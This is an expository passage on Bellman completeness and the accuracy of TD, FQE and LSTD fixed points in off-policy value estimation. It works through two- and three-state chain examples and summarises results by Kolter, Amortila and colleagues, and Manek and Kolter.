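$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top \psi(s'), \qquad r(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top \theta_R.$$

For example, the $d$ features could be the probabilities that a pair belongs to each of $d$ hidden types, where each type has its own distribution over next states. Write $f(s',\pi)$ for the average of $f(s',a')$ over the target policy's actions. Then

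$$(Tf)(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top\Big(\theta_R + \gamma\sum_{s'}\psi(s')\,f(s',\pi)\Big).$$

The bracketed term does not depend on $(s,a)$, so $Tf$ is linear in the features for every policy and every function $f$, even when $f$ is nonlinear.

Completeness requires much less than a linear MDP does, because it concerns only one policy and the functions in the class. For example, if the two-state chain has a single feature that always equals 1, the class contains only constant functions. All rewards on the chain are zero, so the operator turns a constant $c$ into $0.9c$, and the class is complete for every policy. But in a linear MDP with this feature, $P(s' \mid s,a)$ would equal $\psi(s')$ for every pair, so the next state could not depend on the action. The chain does not meet this condition, because "left" leads to state 1 and "right" leads to state 2.

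Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error*, give an example with rewards. An agent starts in the middle of a line of positions and can move left, move right or stay. Only the two ends give a reward, and the agent has just enough time to reach one of them if it never pauses or turns. One feature equals 1 for a rightward move by an agent that has only moved right so far, and the other does the same for leftward moves. The class is complete because an agent can reach a state-action pair with a nonzero feature only by moving in that feature's direction at every step. The example is not a linear MDP with two features, because every policy's transition matrix would then have rank at most 2, and the policy that always stays put has an identity matrix, whose rank grows with the length of the line.

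*Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2019) proves that if a linear class is complete for all policies, then under mild conditions the transitions must also be linear. Suppose two policies differ only in one state $x$, where they choose actions with different features, and a linear $f$ gives those actions different values. The two Bellman images of $f$ then differ by $\gamma P(x \mid s,a)$ times a nonzero constant. Both images are linear in the features, so $P(x \mid s,a)$ must be too. The argument doesn't apply when the only feature is constant, because all actions then have the same features.

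Many papers define completeness using the maximum over next actions, and results based on that definition do not automatically apply to policy evaluation. Zanette and colleagues prove that a linear class can be complete in that sense without containing every policy's value function. For instance, two states with the same features may lead to different next states that offer the same choice of feature values. The best choice is then worth the same in both next states, but a policy may choose well in one and badly in the other, so the original two states can have different values under that policy despite having the same features.

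The difference between completeness and a linear MDP also matters when an algorithm modifies its estimates. Clipping a linear estimate to the range of possible values usually makes it nonlinear. In a linear MDP, the Bellman operator still maps the clipped estimate to a linear function, but completeness guarantees this only for functions already in the class. The same problem affects algorithms that collect their own data and add a bonus to the value of rarely tried actions. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (2026) notes that the Bellman operator does not map the usual quadratic bonuses to linear functions. *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions* (2024) constructs bonuses that it does map to linear functions, but the method's complexity grows exponentially with the number of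 actions.

Quadratic functions form another complete class in control problems with linear dynamics. Suppose the next state is a linear function of the state and action plus independent noise, the target policy is linear, and rewards are quadratic. The expected value of a quadratic function of the next state and action is then a quadratic function of the current state and action. Adding the reward keeps it quadratic, so the class of all quadratic functions, including constants, is complete.

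### Building a complete class

If a class is not complete, we can try adding the missing Bellman images. For a linear class with linear rewards, this means adding each feature's expected next value as a new feature, and repeating until the class stops growing. On the two-state chain, the feature $(1,2)$ has next values $(2,2)$. Adding $(2,2)$ as a feature gives the class of all functions on the two states, so the process stops after one step.

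In larger problems, the process of adding the features that Bellman backups require may stop only when the class is as large as a table, or may never stop. For example, if the state $s$ is a number between 0 and 1 that is squared at every step, and all rewards are zero, then the feature $s$ requires $s^2$, which requires $s^4$, and so on without end.

Jiang and Xie describe a general construction for finite classes. It requires a finite set $\mathcal{M}$ of candidate models of the process, one of which is correct. Write $T_M$ for the Bellman operator of model $M$. Each round adds the image of every current function under every model:

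$$\mathcal{F} \leftarrow \mathcal{F} \cup \{T_M f : f \in \mathcal{F},\ M \in \mathcal{M}\}.$$

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the class starts with only the zero function. After $H$ rounds, it contains every function obtained by applying up to $H$ of these operators to zero. Applying one more operator to a member may give a function outside the class, but dropping the innermost operator from that function gives a member that differs from it by at most $\gamma^H$ everywhere. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 rounds therefore make the class complete to within 0.01.

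Each round multiplies the size of the class by at most $1 + |\mathcal{M}|$, so the logarithm of its size grows in proportion to the number of rounds. With a million models and 44 rounds, the class has up to about $10^{264}$ functions. The amount of data needed depends on the logarithm of the class size, so by the regression bound in the previous section, this class needs only about 35 times as much data as a class of a million functions.

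Methods that use a separate class for the Bellman images can avoid most of this growth. Chen and Jiang use one class for the models' value functions and another for the images of those functions under every model. The second class has at most $|\mathcal{M}|^2$ members, whatever the horizon. Both constructions assume that we can list plausible models of the whole process, and people often choose value-function methods because they can't list such models.

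### Why a larger class can be worse

Adding functions to a class preserves realizability but can break completeness, because the class must then also contain the Bellman images of the new functions. In the two-state chain with equal shares of data and $\gamma = 0.9$, the class loses completeness and then regains it as it grows.

| Function class | Complete | Effect of an FQE round on the error |
|---|---|---|
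| Zero only | Yes | No error |
| Multiples of $(1,2)$ | No | Grows by 8% |
| All functions | Yes | Largest error shrinks by at least 10% |

The same thing can happen when someone adds a feature to a working model. Suppose the chain has a third state that leads only to itself, and states 1, 2 and 3 have 50%, 10% and 40% of the data. A model that uses only a constant is complete, and its error shrinks by 10% a round. Adding a feature with values 1, 2 and 0 at those states enlarges the class, which still contains the true value function, zero. But each FQE round multiplies the new feature's weight by 1.23, so any error in that weight grows without limit.

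In supervised learning, a larger class fits the target at least as well, and the main risk is that it also fits noise, which more data or a held-out test set can address. With FQE, a larger class may fail even with unlimited data, so one can't just add flexibility until the fit is good enough. Chang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Bellman Complete Representations for Offline Policy Evaluation*, point out that standard ways to enrich a linear model, such as adding polynomial features, do not ensure completeness. In the squaring process, for example, no finite set of powers of $s$, other than the constant alone, gives a complete class. Jiang and Xie give this as one reason model selection is so hard when learning from a fixed data set.

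### Learning features that are nearly complete

Chang and colleagues made completeness a training objective. A linear class is complete when the present features linearly predict both the reward and the expected next features, so their method trains a neural network $\phi$ to make these predictions accurate. For deterministic transitions, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\big\|M\phi(s,a) - \gamma\phi(s',\pi)\big\|^2 + \big(\rho^\top\phi(s,a) - r\big)^2\Big] - \lambda\log\det\Sigma$$

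over the network $\phi$, the matrix $M$ and the vector $\rho$. Here $\phi(s',\pi)$ is the average next feature vector under the target policy. The last term rewards features that vary in every direction on the data. Without it, the network could make the first term small by shrinking the features or making many of them nearly identical.

With enough data, the learned features are provably nearly complete and lead to an accurate estimate of the policy's value. The proof assumes that at least one network in the class gives exactly complete features with good coverage, but the others can be arbitrarily bad. Running FQE directly on the network class has a weaker guarantee, because its error bound depends on the inherent Bellman error of the whole class, which can be large even if one set of features is complete.

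The theory also requires $M$ to have norm below 1, so that the parameters stay bounded. Even a table fails this requirement on the two-state chain, where $M$ has norm 1.27. But if the features are linearly independent, completeness ensures that the eigenvalues of $M$ have magnitude at most $\gamma$, so a change of basis can always bring the norm below 1. The requirement therefore restricts how the network represents the class, not which functions the class contains.

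Chang and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robot tasks with camera images as input. For each task, they collected 100,000 transitions with a behaviour policy whose score was 24% to 33% of the target policy's. They ran FQE with linear functions of the learned features. On some tasks, the error grew exponentially over the rounds with features from CURL and SPR, two general-purpose methods for learning representations, but not with the new features.

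To check whether poor coverage caused these failures, they added 100,000 transitions from the target policy, which kept the ratio of that policy's occupancy to the data distribution at or below 2. The estimates based on CURL and SPR still diverged, so poor coverage alone could not explain the failures. Removing the completeness objective on one task, or the coverage term on another, made the estimates worse. The method was about as accurate as FQE with a neural network, and more accurate when they evaluated states from the whole trajectory instead of only the starting states.

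Pavse, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Offline Value Function Learning with Bisimulation-based Representations*, used a softer version of bisimulation. Their method, KROPE, trains features whose inner products measure how similarly two state-action pairs behave. Write $x$ and $y$ for two pairs and $\bar\phi'(x)$ for the expected next features after $x$. The features should satisfy

$$\phi(x)^\top\phi(y) = 1 - \frac{|r(x)-r(y)|}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}} + \gamma\,\bar\phi'(x)^\top\bar\phi'(y).$$

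Pavse and colleagues prove that FQE is stable with features that satisfy this equation. They also prove that grouping pairs at zero distance from each other gives a complete class if different groups have different rewards. That condition is very restrictive. If most rewards are zero, all zero-reward pairs must be in one group, however far each is from the goal.

For linear functions of the features, the equation implies completeness without the condition on rewards. If weights $v_x$ satisfy $\sum_x v_x\phi(x) = 0$, then multiplying the equation by $v_xv_y$ and summing over all $x$ and $y$ makes the left side zero. The reward term and the next-feature term on the right can't be negative, so both must be zero, and $\sum_x v_x\bar\phi'(x) = 0$. Every linear relation among the present features therefore also holds among the expected next features, so $\bar\phi' = B\phi$ for some matrix $B$.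 The reward term is zero only if the weights sum to zero over each set of pairs with the same reward, so the reward is linear in the features too. However, an exact solution needs at least as many features as there are distinct rewards, so with continuous rewards, a network of practical size can satisfy the equation only approximately.

They compared KROPE with seven alternatives on 13 data sets from simulated control tasks, again running linear FQE on the learned features. In the table, a method counts as diverging if its normalised squared error, averaged over 20 trials, was 10 or more.

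| How the network learned its features | Data sets with divergence, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| KROPE | 3 |
| DR3, a penalty against feature collapse | 4 |
| ROPE, an earlier bisimulation method | 5 |
| Chang and colleagues' method without the coverage term | 6 |
| Chang and colleagues' full method | 7 |
| FQE alone | 10 |
| BEER, another penalty against feature collapse | 10 |
| DBC, another bisimulation method | 12 |

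The row for FQE means that linear FQE diverged on ten data sets when it used features from a network trained by FQE. It does not mean that the network itself diverged. On one data set, KROPE diverged while ROPE had an error of only 0.1, so KROPE was not always the best choice.

Chang and colleagues' method did much worse here than in its original tests, which Pavse and colleagues attribute to its sensitivity to tuning. Such sensitivity is a serious drawback in off-policy evaluation, because the true value of the target policy is not available for tuning. In a separate test on two tasks, every KROPE run had an error of at most 1 across all the settings tried.

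KROPE's training can diverge because each target contains inner products of features that the network is still learning. Pavse and colleagues reproduced this divergence on a small process where, as on the two-state chain, one state's value is constrained to be twice another's. KROPE diverged when both transitions in a sampled pair caused this kind of feedback, but usually not when only one did. Learning the features may therefore be easier than learning the values, but it can still diverge through the same mechanism.

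More recent work relies less on completeness. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) gives calibration guarantees without assuming it, but the bound for the method's TD-based refinement step still includes an inherent Bellman error.

### Testing completeness from data

Data can sometimes prove that a linear class is not complete. The test regresses the next features $\phi'$ on the present features $\phi$ to get a matrix $B$, then checks whether the residuals $\phi' - B\phi$ correlate with chosen functions of the state and action. If the class is complete, the residuals average zero at every state and action, so they are uncorrelated with all such functions. On the two-state chain with equal shares, $B = 1.2$ and the residuals are 0.8 at state 1 and −0.4 at state 2, so the class is not complete. The test also works when transitions are random, but passing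 it rules out only the violations that the chosen functions can detect.

The size of a violation is harder to measure because the average squared residual is the sum of the misfit and the random variation in the next features, and one sample per state-action pair isn't enough to separate them. Suppose every state has a single feature equal to $+1$ or $-1$, and all rewards are zero. In one process, each state leads to either feature value with equal probability, so the expected next feature is zero and the class is complete. In another, each state has one fixed next state, but the next feature follows no pattern, so the class is not complete. If no state appears twice in the data, data from the two processes look the same.

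Two independent next states from the same state-action pair would distinguish them, but sampling both usually requires a simulator. Chang and colleagues instead use a second function class to estimate the expected next features, and subtract the estimated noise from the objective. This works if the second class contains those expected features for every network under consideration. That assumption is easier to meet than completeness, because the second class need not be closed under any operator, and enlarging it can only help if there is enough data.

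A test must also use information that the features leave out. Chen and Jiang discuss an example by Sutton and Barto in which two processes look identical if you see only the candidate functions' values at each state. The same function has a different Bellman error in each process, so no method limited to those values can measure that error.

For a neural network, a full test would have to check the Bellman image of every function the network can represent, not just those of a fixed list of features. No test can check Bellman images at state-action pairs missing from the data, but FQE can diverge if the class fails to represent the images at those pairs.

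## How far the fixed point can lie from the true value

So far the function class has usually contained the true value function, so a method that converged to a unique fixed point gave the right answer. In practice, the class rarely contains the true value function exactly. The TD fixed point can then be much less accurate than the best function in the class, even with unlimited data.

The projection $\Pi Q^\pi$ is the function in the class closest to $Q^\pi$ in the $\mu$-norm. Its error is $u = \Pi Q^\pi - Q^\pi$. The size of this error, $\|u\|_\mu$, is the misspecification error, and no method that returns a member of the class can have a smaller error. A method's approximation factor is its error with unlimited data divided by the misspecification error. Least-squares regression on complete returns has a factor of 1 because it finds $\Pi Q^\pi$.

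### The on-policy bound

With on-policy data and a linear class, the factor has a limit that depends only on $\gamma$. Let $f$ be the TD fixed point, so that $f = \Pi Tf$. Since $Q^\pi = TQ^\pi$ and the projected Bellman operator is a $\gamma$-contraction on-policy,

$$\|f - \Pi Q^\pi\|_\mu = \|\Pi Tf - \Pi TQ^\pi\|_\mu \le \gamma\,\|f - Q^\pi\|_\mu.$$

The difference $f - \Pi Q^\pi$ lies in the class and $u$ is orthogonal to the class, so Pythagoras's theorem gives

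$$\|f - Q^\pi\|_\mu^2 = \|f - \Pi Q^\pi\|_\mu^2 + \|u\|_\mu^2 \le \gamma^2\|f - Q^\pi\|_\mu^2 + \|u\|_\mu^2, \quad\text{so}\quad \|f - Q^\pi\|_\mu \le \frac{\|u\|_\mu}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}.$$

The factor is at most 2.3 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 7.1 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári (2023), in *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation*, credit this bound to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's 1997 paper. Using the triangle inequality instead of the Pythagorean theorem gives the looser factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

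*Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, the conference version of the 1997 paper, proves the looser form of the bound, with a factor of $(1-\lambda\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$, for a family of methods called TD($\lambda$). The parameter $\lambda$ sets how much the targets rely on observed rewards rather than on current estimates. The TD method discussed here has $\lambda = 0$. At $\lambda = 1$ the targets are complete returns, and the factor is 1. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy took this as a strong hint that larger values of $\lambda$ give more accurate limits, but noted that in experiments learning was often faster with smaller values.

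The bound limits only the average error under the target policy's long-run distribution. On the two-state chain, this distribution puts all its weight on state 2, so the bound does not limit the error at state 1.

The same calculation works off-policy as long as the earlier contraction condition holds, $\gamma\sqrt\kappa < 1$, where $\kappa$ limits how much one step under the target policy can raise any state-action pair's share. The factor is then at most $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2\kappa}$. On the two-state chain, $\kappa = 1/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of the data from state 1, so the bound is 3.2 at $p = 0.1$ and becomes infinite at $p = 0.19$.

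### Converging to a bad answer when a good one exists

As an example of what can happen beyond that point, suppose the two-state chain has a reward of −0.7 in state 1 and 0.2 in state 2. The true value of state 2 is $0.2/(1-0.9) = 2$, and the true value of state 1 is $-0.7 + 0.9\cdot 2 = 1.1$. The class contains only the pairs $(\theta, 2\theta)$, so it can't represent these values exactly, but $\theta = 1$ is correct at state 2 and off by only 0.1 at state 1.

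Now let a share $p = 0.33$ of the data come from state 1. Then

$$A = 0.4 - 1.2p = 0.004, \qquad b = p\cdot(-0.7) + (1-p)\cdot 2\cdot 0.2 = 0.037,$$

and the fixed point is $\theta = 0.037/0.004 = 9.25$. The estimates are 9.25 and 18.5, where the true values are 1.1 and 2. The error in the $\mu$-norm is 14.3. The best member of the class, $\theta = 1.011$, has an error of 0.054, so the approximation factor is about 264.

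Poor coverage does not cause this error, just as it did not cause LSTD's complete failure at $p = 1/3$. FQE's multiplier is 0.9987, so it converges to 9.25 from any starting point, but it takes about 520 rounds to halve the remaining distance. Starting from zero, it passes the good value $\theta = 1$ after about 86 rounds, reaches 1.15 after 100 and 6.8 after 1,000. Stopping at 100 rounds would give a good estimate by luck, and we could not tell this from the data.

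The fixed point is so far off because it depends on a difference between two large terms. For true values $v_1$ and $v_2$ it equals

$$\theta = 82.5\,v_1 - 40.75\,v_2,$$

whereas the least-squares fit is $0.11\,v_1 + 0.45\,v_2$. If $v_2$ is exactly twice $v_1$, the large terms almost cancel and the fixed point is correct. Raising $v_1$ from 1 to 1.1 upsets the balance and adds 8.25 to $\theta$.

| Share of data at state 1 | Estimates at the fixed point (true values 1.1 and 2) | Approximation factor | FQE |
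|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.04 and 2.07 | 2.3 | Converges |
| 0.2 | 1.13 and 2.25 | 5.2 | Converges |
| 0.3 | 1.75 and 3.5 | 25 | Converges |
| 0.33 | 9.25 and 18.5 | 264 | Converges |
| 0.34 | −3.25 and −6.5 | 134 | Diverges |
| 0.5 | 0.75 and 1.5 | 6.8 | Diverges |
| 0.9 | 0.87 and 1.74 | 4.5 | Diverges |

Convergence and accuracy are separate. At $p = 0.33$ FQE converges to a terrible answer, and at $p = 0.5$ it diverges even though the fixed point, which LSTD would find, is fairly good. When $p$ is near one third, the fixed point is also extremely sensitive to the sample. With 2,000 transitions, the observed share at state 1 would typically differ from 0.33 by about 0.01, and the fixed point is 3 at a share of 0.32 and −3.25 at 0.34.

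These factors do not depend on the rewards, because with two states and one feature the misfit $u$ can only point in one direction. Changing the rewards changes only its size. If $u$ were a tenth as large, the factor at $p = 0.33$ would still be 264, and the error would be 1.4 instead of 14.3.

The error that TD minimises can be zero even when the estimate is far from the true value. For reversible Markov chains, *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* shows that where off-policy TD converges, its limit minimises the projected Bellman error, $\|\Pi Tf - f\|_\mu$. On our chain this error is 0 at $\theta = 9.25$ and 0.019 at $\theta = 1$, so the much worse estimate has the lower error. Before projection, the Bellman errors at $\theta = 9.25$ are 6.7 in state 1 and −1.65 in state 2. The projection removes them because they cancel exactly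 when weighted by the data shares and features.

### Kolter's example and his matrix condition

Kolter (2011) showed in *The Fixed Points of Off-Policy TD* that, with off-policy data, no bound that depends on $\gamma$ alone can limit the ratio of the fixed point's error to the smallest error achievable in the class. In his example, each of two states leads to either state with equal probability, $\gamma = 0.99$, and the true values are 1 and 1.05. The single feature equals 1 in the first state and $1.05 + \epsilon$ in the second, so the class can match the true values to within $\epsilon$. For any $\epsilon > 0$, some data distribution makes the fixed point's error arbitrarily large. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the error goes to infinity as the share of data at the first state approaches about 0.71. The target policy spends half its time in each state, so even at that share the data underrepresent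 the second state by a factor of only about 1.7.

Kolter concluded that convergence is not enough to make an off-policy algorithm good. He then looked for data distributions that do limit the error, and found a condition on the same matrices that the linear methods use. With $Pf$ again standing for the expected next value of $f$, the condition is that

$$\|\Pi Pf\|_\mu \le \|f\|_\mu \quad\text{for every } f \text{ in the class},$$

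which is equivalent to the block-matrix condition from the comparison of assumptions for FQE, TD and LSTD. On-policy data satisfy it because there $P$ never enlarges any function in the $\mu$-norm. Kolter asks for less, since the inequality only has to hold for members of the class, and only after projection.

Under this condition he proved that the approximation factor is at most

$$\frac{1+\gamma\sqrt{\rho}}{1-\gamma}.$$

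Here $\rho$ is a measure of distribution mismatch, not a spectral radius. For each state, take the ratio of its long-run probability under the target policy to its share of the data. Then $\rho$ is the largest of these ratios divided by the smallest. (Kolter writes $\kappa$ for its square root.)

The proof splits the error of the fixed point into a part inside the class and a part outside it:

$$f - \Pi Q^\pi = \gamma\,\Pi P(f - \Pi Q^\pi) + \gamma\,\Pi P\,u.$$

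The function $f - \Pi Q^\pi$ is in the class, so the condition bounds the first term by $\gamma\|f - \Pi Q^\pi\|_\mu$, which is at most $\gamma\|f - Q^\pi\|_\mu$. The misfit $u$ is outside the class, where $P$ can enlarge its norm by a factor of up to $\sqrt\rho$, so the second term is at most $\gamma\sqrt\rho\,\|u\|_\mu$. Adding $\|u\|_\mu$ to these two bounds and solving for $\|f - Q^\pi\|_\mu$ gives the bound.

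The bound is loose, as Kolter acknowledged. With on-policy data, $\rho = 1$ and the factor is 19 at $\gamma = 0.9$, while the argument above gives 2.3. The condition can also be stricter than necessary. In Kolter's example with $\epsilon = 0.001$, the condition holds when the first state has at most about 51% of the data, which excludes the bad region near 71%. On the two-state chain, it fails for every $p$ above zero, including $p = 0.1$, where the factor is only 2.3.

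A mixture of two data distributions that meet the condition also meets it. Kolter used this to design an algorithm that reweights the samples as little as possible to satisfy the condition, then computes the fixed point. In his two-state example, when the original distribution violates the condition, the new weights give the smallest error that TD can achieve. In simulations, the method often did much better than ordinary off-policy TD. But samples from the same state must get the same weight, and similar states should get similar weights. Kolter left open how best to enforce this when there are too many states to list.

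*Proximal Gradient Temporal Difference Learning* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) later adapted the bound by replacing $\rho$ with the largest ratio of the two policies' action probabilities. The paper describes the two quantities as equal, but they can differ. On the two-state chain with $p = 0.5$, the action ratio is 2, while $\rho$ is infinite because the target policy never returns to state 1. The paper's version of the bound is still correct under its assumption that the data follow the behaviour policy's long-run distribution, because one step under the target policy then multiplies a state's share by at most the action ratio.

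Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2021) study average reward per step, without discounting, in *Average-Reward Off-Policy Policy Evaluation with Function Approximation*. They therefore require $\Pi P$ to shrink every function in the class by a fixed proportion, and report that this held reasonably often in processes they generated at random.

### An exact formula for the error

Amortila and colleagues removed the need for any such condition by calculating the error of LSTD exactly. Let $\theta_{\text{LS}}$ be the parameters of the best fit $\Pi Q^\pi$ and substitute them into the fixed-point equation. The Bellman equation for $Q^\pi$ gives

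$$b - A\theta_{\text{LS}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi\,\big(\gamma\,u(s',a') - u(s,a)\big)\big] = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi\,u(s',a')\big].$$

The term with $u(s,a)$ disappears because $u$ is orthogonal to the features. Multiplying by $A^{-1}$ gives

$$\theta_{\text{LSTD}} - \theta_{\text{LS}} = \gamma A^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi\,u(s',a')\big].$$

So LSTD differs from the best fit only if the misfit at the next pair correlates with the current pair's features. If $P$ maps every function orthogonal to the class to a function that is also orthogonal to it, the correlation is zero and LSTD returns the best fit, whatever the data distribution. Otherwise, $A^{-1}$ determines how far the correlation moves LSTD's solution from the best fit.

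On the chain with $p = 0.33$, the best fit is 0.089 too low at state 1 and 0.022 too high at state 2. These errors cancel when weighted by each state's share of the data and its feature. But the next state is always state 2, so the error there is always 0.022. The average feature is 1.67, so the correlation between the current feature and the next state's error is $1.67 \times 0.022 = 0.037$. Multiplying by 0.9 and dividing by $A = 0.004$ gives 8.24, the distance from the best-fit weight of 1.01 to the fixed point at 9.25.

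Bounding each part of this formula separately gives

$$\text{approximation factor of LSTD} \;\le\; \sqrt{1 + \left(\frac{\gamma\,\|\Pi P\|_\mu}{\sigma_{\min}}\right)^2},$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of $\Sigma^{-1/2}A\,\Sigma^{-1/2}$, the matrix that also governs how much data LSTD needs. The 1 under the root is the misfit itself, which Pythagoras adds to the distance between LSTD and the best fit.

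The numerator measures how well the data cover the state-action pairs that the target policy reaches next. $\|\Pi P\|_\mu$ is the largest factor by which one step under the target policy, followed by projection, can increase a function's $\mu$-norm. It is large when common pairs in the data lead to rare ones, and usually infinite when they lead to pairs missing from the data. It stays finite in that case only if, for each missing pair, the current pair's feature vector, weighted by the probability of moving to the missing pair, averages to zero over the data.

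The denominator measures how close the fixed-point equation is to having no unique solution. It can be tiny even when the data have full coverage. Under Kolter's condition, the denominator is at least $1-\gamma$, and $\|\Pi P\|_\mu$ is always at most $\sqrt\rho$, so the new bound implies a slightly sharper version of his.

For the chain at $p = 0.33$, $\|\Pi P\|_\mu = 1.18$ and $\sigma_{\min} = 0.0013$, so the large error comes from the near-singular equation, and coverage is harmless. The bound is about 796, three times the actual factor, because it allows for the misfit to be entirely at state 2, whose value every target uses. Most of the actual misfit is at state 1, where it doesn't affect any target.

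There is a similar result for the largest error at any state. Suppose that no feature vector is longer than 1. In the sup norm, the factor of LSTD is then at most

$$1 + \frac{1+\gamma}{\sigma_{\min}(A)}.$$

This bound has no coverage term because its assumption is stronger. A small misfit in the sup norm means that some function in the class is accurate everywhere, including at states missing from the data. To apply the bound to the chain, we must halve the features, which reduces $A$ to 0.001 and gives a bound of 1,901. The actual factor is 247.5, since the largest error is 0.067 for the best fit in this norm and 16.5 for the fixed point. Amortila and colleagues also give a version that keeps all the matrices together instead of bounding them separately, and for the chain it equals 247.5 exactly.

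### When no estimator can do better

An estimator other than LSTD might use the same data better, depending on what the learner observes and which states the data include. Amortila and colleagues distinguish a learner that observes the states from one that observes only their features, a setting called aliasing.

When states are aliased, the data may not determine their true values, even if every state is included. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, a single feature always equals 1, and the data come equally from two states. In one process, state 1 gives a reward of 1 and leads to state 2, which gives no reward and leads back to itself. The true values are 1 and 0. A second process has the same transitions, but each state gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, so both states have a true value of 5. A learner that observes only features and rewards gets the same distribution of data from both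 processes.

The class contains the true value function of the second process, so the misspecification error there is zero and any answer other than 5 makes the factor infinite. The estimator must therefore return 5. In the first process, the best constant is 0.5, with an error of 0.5, while 5 has an error of 4.5, which is about 9 times as large. LSTD also returns 5, and the upper bound on its factor is 12.8. Amortila and colleagues vary the discount factor and the data shares to show that the bound is close to optimal for a wide range of both of its terms.

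The argument relies on measuring performance by a ratio. An answer of 2.75 would have an error of about 2.3 in both processes, which many people would prefer to an error of either 0 or 4.5, but it is infinitely bad when measured by the ratio.

A learner that sees the states can also be forced into a large error if some states are missing from the data. Amortila and colleagues construct processes with five states, where the data cover only three and the rewards in the other two are unknown. Each possible pair of unknown rewards gives different true values at the three observed states, and these values together form a plane. The function class is a line at a small angle to this plane. If the unknown rewards are zero, the true value function is zero and lies in the class, so by the same argument the estimator must return zero. But other rewards, with the same data, give true values that are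 far from zero and very close to the line. The estimator still returns zero in those cases, even though the class contains a good approximation.

The smallest singular value controls the angle between the line and the plane. As the singular value shrinks, every estimator's worst-case factor grows. When the line lies in the plane, this factor is infinite even if the class contains the true value function. When the factor is large, no estimator can improve on LSTD's worst case by much more than a constant factor such as 2. A similar construction gives a lower bound of $\tfrac12 + \gamma/\sigma_{\min}(A)$ in the sup norm for discount factors above about 0.7.

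In the complete results below, "LSTD's bound" means the bound for the relevant norm. This bound is optimal up to constant factors over the ranges the proofs cover.

| States in the data | What the learner sees | Best factor in the $\mu$-norm | Best factor in the sup norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibly some missing | Features only | LSTD's bound | LSTD's bound |
| Possibly some missing | States | LSTD's bound | LSTD's bound |
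| All | Features only | LSTD's bound | $2/(1-\gamma)$ |
| All | States | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the learner can estimate every reward and transition and solve for the true values. In the row above, the sup-norm result comes from an estimator that treats each distinct feature vector as a state, estimates rewards and transition probabilities between these artificial states, and solves the resulting model. Its factor of 20 at $\gamma = 0.9$ holds no matter how close $A$ is to singular. However, the estimator needs more data because it learns a separate value for each feature vector and gains nothing from their similarity.

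These lower bounds apply to families of problems that share the same values of the two terms, so they do not show that LSTD is the best choice for each individual problem. On the chain at $p = 0.33$, a table with one value per state would still recover the true values, so LSTD's factor of 264 there comes from the method, not from missing information. The results also concern the whole value function, and estimating only its average over starting states can be easier. A guarantee can also come from a small inherent Bellman error, which neither implies a small misspecification error nor follows from one.

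### Why a penalty on large parameters may not help

When estimates are implausibly large, a natural response is to penalise large parameters. With a penalty $\eta\|\theta\|^2$, the fixed point becomes

$$\theta(\eta) = (A + \eta I)^{-1}b.$$

In ordinary regression, the matrix in place of $A$ has no negative eigenvalues, so a larger penalty always shrinks the parameters. With off-policy data, $A$ can have negative eigenvalues, and adding the penalty $\eta$ can move one of them closer to zero, which makes the inverse larger.

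Manek and Kolter (2022), in *The Pitfalls of Regularization in Off-Policy TD Learning*, show this on a chain with three states. From each state the process moves to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities ¼, ¼ and ½, and $\gamma = 0.99$. The true values are 1, 2.2 and 1.05, and two features can represent them almost exactly. If 90% of the data come from state 3 and 5% from each of the others, the fixed point without a penalty is accurate. But $A$ has an eigenvalue of about −0.063, so the error becomes infinite at $\eta = 0.0634$. Solving their equations at several penalties gives these estimates:

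| Penalty $\eta$ | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 0.01 | 1.30 | 2.49 | 1.28 |
| 0.05 | 6.43 | 8.59 | 5.43 |
| 0.1 | −2.68 | −2.78 | −2.07 |
| 1 | −0.14 | −0.07 | −0.09 |

TD converges here only when the penalty $\eta$ exceeds 0.0634, and then all three estimates are negative, which is the wrong sign and worse than predicting zero everywhere. FQE on the two-state chain with equal shares also gives the wrong sign at every penalty large enough for convergence. A common safeguard sets a minimum penalty that rules out negative eigenvalues, but here that minimum excludes every penalty that gives good estimates.

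Manek and Kolter also prove that for some data distributions no penalty at all, including none, beats predicting zero. They call such models vacuous. Their example uses the same three states, but the two-state chain can show it with one parameter. Change the reward in state 1 to −0.9, so that the true values are 0.9 and 2, and let $p = 0.32$. Then $A = 0.016$ and $b = -0.016$, and

$$\theta(\eta) = \frac{-0.016}{0.016 + \eta}.$$

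Without a penalty, $\theta = -1$ and the estimates are −1 and −2. A penalty moves them towards zero, but they remain negative and are therefore less accurate than estimates of zero. TD and FQE both converge, and $\theta = 1$ would have been wrong by only 0.1 at one state. Stopping early doesn't help either, because when FQE starts at zero, it moves in the wrong direction from the first round.

A penalty can also do harm indirectly. Emphatic TD methods weight each update so that off-policy data behave like on-policy data. One of them, COF-PAC, learns these weights with a TD-like procedure and penalises both the weights' model and the value model. On the three-state chain with data shares of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, Manek and Kolter found that COF-PAC gives accurate values without penalties. But a penalty of about 0.0002 on the weights' model shifts the effective data distribution enough to make the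 fixed-point equation for the values nearly singular. Penalising the value model as well never brought the error much below that of predicting zero.

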